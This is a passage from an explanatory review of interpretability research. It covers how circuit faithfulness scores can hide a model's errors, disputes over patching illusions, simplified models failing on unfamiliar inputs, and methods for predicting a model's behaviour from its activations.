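| Related inputs | Mostly real records with one or two different features | Edits that an investigator thought might matter |
| What the predictor had to guess | The model's new answer | Whether the rate of a behaviour would change by at least 30 points |
| What it saw without an explanation | Both inputs and the first answer | The whole conversation and a description of the edit |

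The choice of cases may matter most. A self-explanation that lists sensible considerations will often be right about an ordinary decision, which would explain why other models' explanations worked almost as well. CHIVE selects behaviour that sensible considerations don't predict. For example, Qwen3-8B's explanation for picking *Phineas and Ferb* was that the show was famous. Anyone might have guessed that reason, but the real cause was the show's position in the list.

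Many failures are also unexpected, so the CHIVE result is probably the better guide to how far we can trust a model's account of its own mistakes. Researchers could check this by calculating NSG separately for the decisions that the models got wrong on the patient records. They could also try the activation tools on the same records, which neither study did.

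## Do circuits reproduce a model's errors as well as its successes?

Unlike the tools tested on the CHIVE claims, circuit methods change a model's activations as well as reading them. But researchers usually propose a circuit to explain how a model does a task, and an explanation of its correct answers may leave out what causes its errors.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

To look for a circuit, researchers run a model on a prompt and on an altered version that should get a different answer. They then repeat one run, replacing a single component's activation with its value from the other run, and measure how much the output changes. The components that change the output most, or the connections between them, make up the circuit.

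To score the circuit, researchers run the model on new prompts and ablate every component outside the circuit. Under mean ablation, each ablated component outputs its average over a set of altered prompts. Under resample ablation, it outputs the value it had on one altered prompt. If the circuit is mostly responsible for the model's output, that output should barely change.

In circuit research, "faithfulness" often means a score for how well the circuit preserves the model's average performance. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* bases this score on the margin, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the strongest wrong one. A negative margin means an error. If m is the average margin over all prompts, then

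F = (m of the circuit − m with everything ablated) ÷ (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

Suppose a model gets nine prompts right and one wrong:

| | Margin on each of the nine | Margin on the tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.60 |
| Circuit | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.57 |
| Everything ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F is 2.57 ÷ 2.60, or about 0.99, which is a nearly perfect score. But the circuit gives the right answer on the only prompt where the model fails, so it can't explain that failure.

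Calculating the ratio separately for each prompt would expose the problem, because the average distance from a perfect 1 would be 0.21 instead of 0.01. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares these two ways of averaging and prefers the ratio of averages, because a single prompt's ratio can become huge when the model's own margin is close to zero. The margin is often that small when the model makes an error.

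### A task with two names

Researchers have tested many circuit methods on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", and the typical wrong one is "Courtney".

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Some of the heads detect that "Courtney" appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to steer a third group, the Name Movers, away from the repeated name. The Name Movers then copy the remaining name into the output. The circuit also includes Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to.

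In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which this circuit differed most from the full model, as measured by KL divergence, the score used in ALMANACS. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst of a million cases. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspected that components outside the circuit respond to such objects.

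### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, published in September 2026, measures agreement separately for a model's successes and its errors. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives, so a different wrong answer doesn't count.

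The researchers had GPT-2 small choose between the two names in 100,000 new sentences, and it chose the wrong name in 884. They tested the manual circuit from 2022 and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates the effect of each connection mathematically, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to drop.

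| Circuit | F, mean ablation | Correct agreement | Error agreement | F, resample ablation | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

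Under mean ablation, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of GPT-2 small's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Choosing between the two names at random would match about half the errors. The circuits matched fewer because they usually chose the right name when GPT-2 small chose the wrong one.

Under mean ablation, the manual circuit gets about 99.4% of its answers right, slightly more than the 99.1% for GPT-2 small, the model it is supposed to explain. The circuit agrees with the model on 98.8% of all sentences, which is slightly lower than the 99.1% agreement we would get by predicting that the model is always right.

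This is hard to see from the faithfulness scores. Edge Pruning has the highest score under mean ablation and the lowest error agreement. Its score is above 1 because its average margin is larger than the model's. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also notes that the score isn't limited to the range from 0 to 1. A circuit can get a larger margin than the model by leaving out components that work against the right answer, and those components may cause the model's errors.

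Faithfulness scores can also mislead researchers who use them to choose a circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found cases where an automated method had already produced a better circuit, but a worse one scored better on faithfulness. Among the misranked pairs in one setting, the circuit with the better score performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on held-out inputs than the other circuit.

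### Other explanations for the gap

GPT-2 small made only 135 errors on the 13,000 sentences used for discovery, so a circuit might miss errors because there were so few in the data used to find it. But the gap also appeared where errors were common. Gemma-2, a small Google model, got 38% of the discovery examples wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of the model's right answers on new questions but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

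When the researchers gave errors more weight during discovery, making them count for half of ACDC's objective on the two-name task, average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The objective of the automated methods was not to reward right answers but to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes.

Small margins are a better explanation in some settings. If the model barely prefers one answer, a small difference between the circuit and the model can reverse the choice. The researchers therefore compared errors with right answers that had equally small margins. For the manual circuit under mean ablation, agreement with the model was 94.9% on these right answers and 14.8% on the errors, so small margins explain little of that circuit's gap.

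For Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, close decisions explain the whole gap between how often circuits reproduce right answers and errors. A circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were close. On an easier set of science questions, Gemma-2's circuits at several sizes still matched right answers more often than errors after the same adjustment, by 15 to 21 points.

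The results also depend on the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier evidence that small changes in ablation can considerably alter faithfulness scores. In the table above, resample ablation narrows every gap, partly by making the circuits worse at reproducing right answers. The manual circuit reproduced only 10.0% of errors under a third method, which tunes the replacement values to keep the output close to the model's.

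Something similar happened on another task, in which a small model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the manual circuit's gap from 41 points to 8, but mainly because correct agreement fell from 77% to 47%, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

EAP-IG did much better on the Python task. Under mean ablation, its circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. Both rates were far above chance, since there were 14 possible answers. The circuit reproduced more errors than any other circuit tested on that task, but it had the lowest faithfulness score, 0.651.

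### Restoring the missing heads

The researchers then tried to repair the manual circuit for the two-name task. They searched 3,574 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence, and added those that helped the circuit reproduce more of the model's errors without losing many right answers. The original circuit had 26 heads, each working at a set position, and the final version added 63 combinations.

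They tested it on 26,000 sentences kept out of the search, including 225 that GPT-2 small got wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers.

This makes the extended circuit a better predictor of failure than the original. When the original circuit chose the wrong name, GPT-2 small also did so in about 16% of cases. When the extended circuit chose the wrong name, the model did so in about 38% of cases. The model's overall error rate was 0.9%.

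Two controls suggest that the choice of heads mattered. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%, so adding heads at random helps somewhat, but much less. For the second control, the researchers gave the original circuit a constant bias towards the repeated name, set so that correct agreement fell by the same amount. This reproduced only 20% of the errors, so the extra heads must do more than make the circuit choose "Courtney" more often.

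To find out how the wrong name wins, the researchers traced the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two routes:

- **Weaker steering away from the repeated name.** The restored heads carry information about the object, such as "bone", which changes the signal from the S-inhibition heads. The Name Movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Putting just this changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.
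- **Weaker retrieval of the right name.** Five heads in the first layer change how the network represents the right name. The Name Movers then retrieve it less, and the Negative Name Movers retrieve it more. Transferring this change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

To check the first route, the researchers replaced the object information from the restored heads with information from the word "snack", leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The circuit then gave the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases. When they held the S-inhibition signal fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. They still don't know what about a particular object causes the trouble.

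The repair made the circuit more than three times as large, which makes it harder to understand. On a fresh set of 5,200 sentences, the loss of correct agreement was 0.85 points, above the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set. They also traced only one circuit, for one task, in a small, old model.

### A condition that held up and a mechanism that didn't

The object also mattered in a separate study of GPT-2 small. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that the model failed on 42 of 45 sentences in which someone handed over "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 with other objects. These aren't the same errors as in the other study, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely instead of choosing between two names, so continuing with "the guard" would count as a failure.

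The search for the cause led to a sparse autoencoder feature labelled as relating to cryptographic keys. It was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. A natural explanation was that GPT-2 small confused door keys with encryption keys, and that this disrupted its choice of name.

The researchers generated four more sets of sentences from the same templates. The claim "It fails on the keys" held up, with failure rates between 75% and 93% across all five sets, but the proposed mechanism did not. Ablating the feature should have restored the right answers, but accuracy on these sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature was also the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five sets. The cause may still be spread over several features or located in an earlier layer.

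### Mechanisms behind arithmetic errors

Arithmetic is useful for this kind of research because a proposed mechanism often implies which new problems the model should get wrong, though not all studies test this. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how Llama3-8B and other models do simple calculations. They found a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each support answers that fit a rough pattern. For example, one neuron supports subtraction answers between 150 and 180. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, but the researchers built it using only problems that the model got right.

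They then compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that it fails when too few apply. The heuristics did give the right answer slightly less total support on those problems. This is close to restating that the model chose a different answer, and the researchers didn't use it to predict errors on new problems.

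A circuit may not be necessary if the goal is only to predict errors. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes that predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a model's answer was right.

Repairing a model doesn't necessarily identify the cause of its errors either. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied models that write the wrong number of closing brackets in code. They proposed that unreliable components drown out reliable ones, so they amplified the reliable attention heads. This raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on unseen prompts from 0% to about 100% on the harder versions of the task. But in Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough. A successful repair can therefore show that some heads can fix the problem without showing what caused it.

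Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, came closer to predicting new failures. They asked four small models to check worked solutions to addition problems. The circuits relied on "consistency heads", which compare the result of the sum with the final answer. If a model only checks that these two numbers match, it should miss a mistake that appears in both, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

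The prediction held. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of cases correctly when the mistake appeared in one place, but only 12% when it appeared in both. The other models also had serious difficulty. The prediction wasn't completely blind, because the researchers had already looked at the heads' activity on such prompts. However, they had built the circuit from cases the model judged correctly.

Replacing the activations of six consistency heads was enough to control Qwen's verdicts. All four models could do the sums themselves, but they computed the result in later layers, after the check. Feeding activations from a later layer into an early one improved Qwen's detection of repeated mistakes by about 81 percentage points.

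### Predicting which sums will go wrong

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, made more detailed predictions, but based them on probes rather than a circuit. Language models write the first digit of a sum before the others, so they have to anticipate any carrying. The researchers proposed that models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the last digits. A model that looks only one digit ahead would have to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

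The researchers wrote 100 problems for each of five carrying situations. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B got the first digit right in 99% to 100% of cases where looking one digit ahead was enough, but in only 71% to 86% of cases where it wasn't. The explanation correctly identified the hard problems, but the models did better on them than the 50% expected from pure guessing.

The paper also reports a close match on ordinary sums of two numbers, with a predicted accuracy of 97.4% for the first digit and measured accuracies of 94.6% to 98.0%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally common, but random digits add up to 9 about 10% of the time. With that correction, guessing on those sums would give an overall accuracy of 95%.

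A stronger test used Llama-3, which reads and writes numbers in chunks of three digits. It added three-digit numbers accurately because it produces the whole answer at once. The explanation implies that the model should still make errors on six-digit sums when a carry starts more than one digit beyond the first chunk. Its accuracy on the affected digit did drop sharply in those cases, so the explanation held for a different model and longer numbers.

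Limited lookahead accounts for only some of the errors of larger models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading 2025 models on sums with up to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were failures to carry when a column added up to 10, or unnecessary carries when it added up to 9, which is roughly what limited lookahead would produce. But when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors, they had mostly added the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. GPT-5 reads digits in chunks of three and was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which suggests that its errors had more to do with tokenisation.

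## Why can an explanation fit the training distribution and fail outside it?

The limited-lookahead explanation held for a second model and longer numbers, but most of GPT-5's errors followed a different pattern. Explanations can fail on new inputs for several reasons. The original data may fit more than one explanation, so people can choose the wrong one without noticing. An explanation may summarise a network's activations on that data and omit details that matter only for other inputs. The model may also process unfamiliar inputs differently, so an explanation that is right about the original data doesn't apply to them.

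### Doctors and men

The imaginary translation model that Lee and colleagues describe has a neuron that triggers the masculine article in Spanish. It might detect either doctors or men, who are the same people in the training data. The two explanations differ only on sentences missing from that data:

| Sentence about | In the training data? | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
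|---|---|---|---|
| A male doctor | Yes | Active | Active |
| A female nurse | Yes | Inactive | Inactive |
| A female doctor | No | Active | Inactive |
| A male nurse | No | Inactive | Active |

Either of the missing sentences would separate these explanations, but researchers need both to rule out two other possibilities. The neuron might respond only to male doctors, in which case it would be inactive on both sentences, or it might respond to anyone who is male or a doctor, in which case it would be active on both.

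Four rules therefore fit the training data perfectly. If every doctor in the data also wore a white coat, and nobody else did, six of the eight combinations of properties would be missing and 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit.

Which explanation is correct matters to a developer trying to make the model fairer. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is choosing a gender by profession, and the neuron's activity on "The doctor lost a stethoscope" is evidence of bias in that translation. If the neuron detects men, its effect on the article isn't bias, and suppressing it could damage correct translations of sentences about men.

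Real data usually contains some exceptions, but they may be too rare to help. Suppose a test set has 500 sentences about doctors, 10 of them women, and 500 about nurses, 10 of them men. If the neuron really detects men, "it detects doctors" will still be right about 980 of the 1,000 sentences. In a hospital where half the doctors and half the nurses are women, it would be right only half the time. The researchers could have noticed the problem by scoring the 20 exceptions separately. (A model's training data can be just as ambiguous about which rule the model should learn.)

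Even one method applied twice to the same data can give different explanations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values. For Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature may still be only one of several ways to describe the activations.

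*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, made a model treat a meaningless codename as a known function, such as division by four. Retraining with different random seeds gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions. The mechanism found by studying one vector is therefore not the only possible one, though the difference in direction alone doesn't show that the vectors would act differently on new inputs.

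### The dispute over illusions

Researchers often try to choose between explanations by changing a network's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this method can produce an "interpretability illusion". They studied patching along a direction, which transfers one combination of activations from one run to another and leaves the rest unchanged.

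Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden values:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Here the input affects the output through h₃. The value h₁ changes with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run where the input was 5. Replacing h₃ correctly changes the output to 5. Patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally also changes it to 5. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds the average difference, 2, to each. The hidden values become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that h₁ and h₂ carry the signal, although h₂ never changes in normal use.

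Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. They looked for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. In a layer that seemed to contribute little to the task, patching along one direction removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

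They also found a direction that passed this check, in the main stream of activations that later layers read from. Patching along it removed 141% of the preference, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. After the same adjustment, patching still removed 127.5%. The researchers also found misleading directions after replacing a layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one reveals little about what the layer has learned.

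In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling these directions illusions. They argued that the check would also reject h₃, the correct answer in the small network. Lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction can't affect the output either. When they removed that part, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8.

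This figure depends on how the researcher scales what remains of the direction. Wu and colleagues left it at its shortened length, but patching normally uses a direction of length 1, which makes the output 5 again. The combination of h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 after the same steps, so the check can't distinguish the right direction from the misleading one in this network.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. The misleading direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the better direction, and they considered 4% a failure to find any relevant structure. They pointed out that halving the model's preference for the right name can mean very little, since a fall in that name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as about half. Makelov and colleagues had argued that consistently halving the preference still matters,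 because several components often contribute to one signal and three with the same effect would reverse the answer.

In their second experiment on real models, Makelov and colleagues patched activations to change the facts a model stated. For example, patching in activations from a prompt about the Colosseum might make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction might only mean "return the other prompt's answer" and would probably not work for other facts.

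The small network proves Makelov and colleagues' central point, that a successful patch doesn't establish what carries the signal in normal use. Wu and colleagues are also right to object to the experiment on facts, because it didn't test unseen facts and so couldn't distinguish a general mechanism from a direction fitted to one pair. The two groups mostly agree about GPT-2, since neither thinks the weak direction explains how the model predicts a name.

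A patch can also put a network into a state that no input produces, such as the hidden values 3, 2 and 1. Replacing h₃ alone does this too, giving 1, 0 and 5, so reaching one of these states is not enough reason to reject a patch. Researchers need other evidence, such as whether the patched values vary in ordinary runs and whether the direction works on examples they didn't fit it to.

### Explanations computed from data

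People often study a network through a simplified copy that is easier to understand. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether such copies still behave like the original on new kinds of input (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2024).

The researchers used bracket-matching languages, also known as Dyck languages. A sequence belongs to one of these languages if every opening bracket is closed by one of the same type in the right order. For example, "([]){}" belongs, but "([)]" doesn't. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. To choose the next closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket still open, which may be far back. These languages suit the purpose because researchers always know the right closing bracket and can change the brackets' pattern or depth.

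Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer models on 200,000 sequences containing 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The models were almost perfect on unseen patterns of opening and closing, but about 75% accurate on sequences with deeper nesting. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the bracket that needed closing.

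The second layer computes attention by comparing vectors from different positions. The researchers took these vectors from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the dimensions along which they varied most. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On unseen patterns its predictions diverged considerably, although the original model was still almost always right. Anyone who used the simplified model to look for failures in the original would have predicted many that didn't happen.

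The few dimensions the method kept captured coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even. Finer information may vary too little in the training sequences for the method to keep it, but the original model seems to need it on unfamiliar patterns.

A simplified version of the model, with eight dimensions, reproduced some of the original's errors. At shallower depths, both models tended to make mistakes by attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Beyond depth 10, their mistakes diverged, and the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The simplified model therefore explained some familiar errors reasonably well but predicted new ones poorly.

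Another simplification made the opposite mistake. Attention normally spreads over several positions, but one-hot attention puts all of it on the position with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but gave other positions enough to make the answer wrong. One-hot attention removed this interference, so the simplified model didn't reproduce some of the failures that the researchers would have wanted to predict. This simplification used no training data, so avoiding such data doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold outside the training distribution.

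Friedman and colleagues also trained somewhat larger models to predict the next character in Java functions, with brackets nested up to three deep. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. The simplified models matched the originals' predictions more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Within Java, they did not match clearly less often when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, perhaps because the surrounding code also helps to predict which bracket comes next.

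The gap was larger when a model had to track something exactly, such as which bracket to close or a name from earlier in the function. One head seemed to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Simplifying this head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The comparison included only characters that the original models predicted correctly, so it can show where the simplified models wrongly predicted a failure, but not where they missed one.

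Including unfamiliar inputs when computing the simplification might reduce these gaps but may not remove them, because the method keeps whatever varies most, and a feature can matter to the output while varying only a little. Friedman and colleagues compare this to research on the retina, which long relied on simple bars and grids. Researchers needed more natural images to discover cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

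### Features and mechanisms that change with the data

An explanation can also fail outside the training distribution because the model's own processing changes there. One-hot attention described the bracket models well up to the depth they were trained on, but at greater depths more of their attention went to the wrong brackets, so refitting the same description on better data wouldn't solve the problem.

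For large language models, it is harder to tell whether an explanation fails because of the model or because of the researchers' tool. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusal that was found on chat-formatted data and failed to generalise when the same model was given text from the web. The model may represent refusal differently outside a chat, or the autoencoder may have learned a feature specific to the chat data.

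In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) varied an autoencoder's training data while keeping the model being explained the same. They trained pairs of autoencoders with different random seeds and measured the share of features that appeared in both. For Pythia 2.8B, the share was 29% when the training text came from Pythia itself, 22% for two collections of instructions, and 13% for a third. They hypothesized that text unlike a model's usual data makes the features less stable.

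Self-generated text had no such advantage over ordinary web text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the share was about 9% with its own text and between 9% and 11% with two web collections. These results show that the choice of training data can affect which features an autoencoder finds, but the explained model may still use the same mechanisms for each kind of text.

Steering vectors raise the same problem. Researchers often compute one by averaging the differences between a model's activations on contrasting prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that on datasets where steering works well, the individual differences tend to point in similar directions, and the average stabilises after fewer examples. When the directions vary, the average may describe few of the examples well. A behaviour with one name might then have several representations,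 even within one dataset.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare steering vectors computed from different sets of questions that contain the same planted cue. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For Gemma-3 12B, the vectors from two question sets and from all the sets pooled were similar to one another, but the vector from a third set was not. That vector came from an early layer of the network, so the difference may be due more to the layer than to the questions.

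For Qwen-3.5 9B, the similarities ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions. Yet steering with these vectors did not change the model's behaviour. Similar directions in two datasets are therefore not enough to establish a shared mechanism, and researchers still have to test what each direction does.

### Faithfulness scores on new data

Faithfulness scores can also mislead when the data changes. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested five methods that highlight the words behind a text classifier's output. They measured faithfulness partly by how much the classifier's confidence in its answer fell when they removed the highlighted words. They expected lower scores on unfamiliar text, but in many cases the scores were higher.

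They included a baseline that highlighted words at random, and its score often rose too. The results for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews show why this matters. DeepLift and scaled attention are two of the highlighting methods, and each advantage is the method's score minus the random score:

| Test data | DeepLift | Random words | DeepLift's advantage | Scaled attention's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
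| Yelp reviews | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| SST (single sentences) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

DeepLift appears to become more faithful on unfamiliar text, but its advantage over randomly chosen words stays the same. This is probably because removing any words, important or not, disturbs the classifier more on this text.

In another test, a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments judged reviews of groceries. Random highlighting scored 0.27, better than DeepLift (0.25) and plain attention (0.22). Only scaled attention, which also accounts for how sensitive the output is to each attention score, beat random highlighting in every test. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on unfamiliar data only if it does.

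Later work on images found that fidelity fell instead of rising. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) studied heatmaps for models that identify animals in photographs from fixed cameras in the wild. With ordinary training, the heatmaps' fidelity score averaged 0.78 at familiar camera locations and 0.58 at unfamiliar ones. Two training methods designed to cope with distribution shift had smaller drops, but they scored only 0.60 and 0.52 at unfamiliar locations.

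Even when a model named the right animal, its heatmap sometimes highlighted tree branches. The researchers regard such heatmaps as unreliable, but if the model did rely on the branches, the heatmap would be faithful and the flaw would be in the model.

Fidelity scores can also differ between groups within one dataset. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity as how well a simple explanatory model reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. They used records on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. One of the methods, LIME, fits a simple formula around each case.

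When LIME explained a neural network's predictions of who would pass the bar exam, its fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average. For predictions about intensive care and reoffending, the gap was less than 1 point.

For income, fidelity differed by about 21 points between men and women, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 7 points below the average. That sex must therefore have made up about two-thirds of the people in the data, so the majority can also get the poorer explanations. If its share rose from two-thirds to 90% in a new setting, average fidelity would fall by about 5 points even if fidelity for each sex stayed the same.

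SHAP, another method in the study, had no gaps when it used every available feature, but it did when the researchers limited it to fewer features, which people often do to keep explanations short.

Giving more weight to the cases that LIME got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. For decision-tree explanations, using equal numbers of examples from each group made little difference on most datasets. Making the explained model fairer usually narrowed the gaps without closing them. Because no fix worked everywhere, Balagopalan and colleagues advise telling users about the gaps that remain.

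### Saying where an explanation applies

An explanation may not need to hold everywhere to be correct. For example, an account of how a model handles brackets up to depth 10 can be correct even if it fails at depth 15.

An author can rescue almost any explanation by limiting its scope after seeing the results. The claim "The neuron detects doctors, in text where all doctors are men" can't be wrong about the training data, but it doesn't help someone looking for gender bias. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that a theory should extend beyond the observations it was designed to explain. They also endorse the "Bender Rule", under which researchers name the languages they studied, because papers about "language models" often cover mainly English.

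It is better to state the range of inputs before testing, in terms that other people can check. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for a negative result. It found autoencoder features for the polite and apologetic wording of refusals, but none that marked confabulation (made-up answers). It limits this claim to one autoencoder's features at one location in the network, and notes that the model could still carry a signal that these features don't capture.

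The evidence may also fit more than one explanation. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to report all the explanations their evidence can't distinguish between, and the conditions under which a conclusion should generalize. For the translation model, "this neuron responds to doctors, to men or to some combination" would be an accurate report until someone tested the two missing kinds of sentence.

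Once the range is stated, the most informative tests are just inside and just outside it. For the bracket models, this means comparing depths 9 and 10 with depths 11 and 12. The sequences should all be the same length, because deeper nesting tends to make them longer and length alone might cause errors.

Each kind of change needs its own test. In the bracket languages, the simplified models failed on deeper nesting. In the Java experiment, deeper nesting made no clear difference but a change of programming language did, so testing the code models only on deeper nesting would have missed the effect of changing the language.

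## Can a model's internals predict its behaviour under distribution shift?

Developers can test a model only on changes they have thought of, and they need to know the right answers to score the tests. A model's activations are available for any input, so researchers have asked whether activations can show how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of one model's answers were wrong. Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule each of several hundred small models would follow.

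### Transplanting a value between prompts

Huang and colleagues reason that a model that reliably gets a task right must use some consistent method. Its answer to an unfamiliar input is probably right if it uses the same method, and suspect otherwise. Their main technique, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model uses that method by moving part of its computation from one prompt to another.

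In the two-name task, the model completes prompts such as "Sara and Courtney were working at the shop. Courtney decided to give a bone to". It can work out whether the unrepeated name came first or second and then copy the name in that position. The position is an intermediate value that the model computes from the prompt and uses to choose its answer.

Counterfactual simulation has four steps:

1. The researchers collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, called the verified set. They copy part of the activations from one verified prompt into another, and software adjusts which part to copy until the model answers as if only the position had changed.
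2. They run the model on a test prompt and record its answer and activations.
3. They transplant the part that carries the position from the test prompt into k verified prompts.
4. They count how often the model then gives the answer that the transplanted position implies.

If v is the activation for a verified prompt and t is the activation for the test prompt, the transplant replaces v with

v + P(t − v),

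where P keeps only the part of the difference that carries the position. The score is

S = (1/k) × Σᵢ [answer to verified prompt i after the transplant = expected answer].

The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so S is the share of transplants that work as expected.

Suppose the test prompt contains the names of Chinese poets, which never appear in the verified set: "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the shop. Du Fu decided to give a bone to". The model answers "Li Bai", the first name. In one verified prompt, Sara and Courtney are at the shop and Sara gives something away, so the model normally answers "Courtney", the second name. If the model reached "Li Bai" by working out that the answer was the first name, the transplant should change its answer to the verified prompt from "Courtney" to "Sara".

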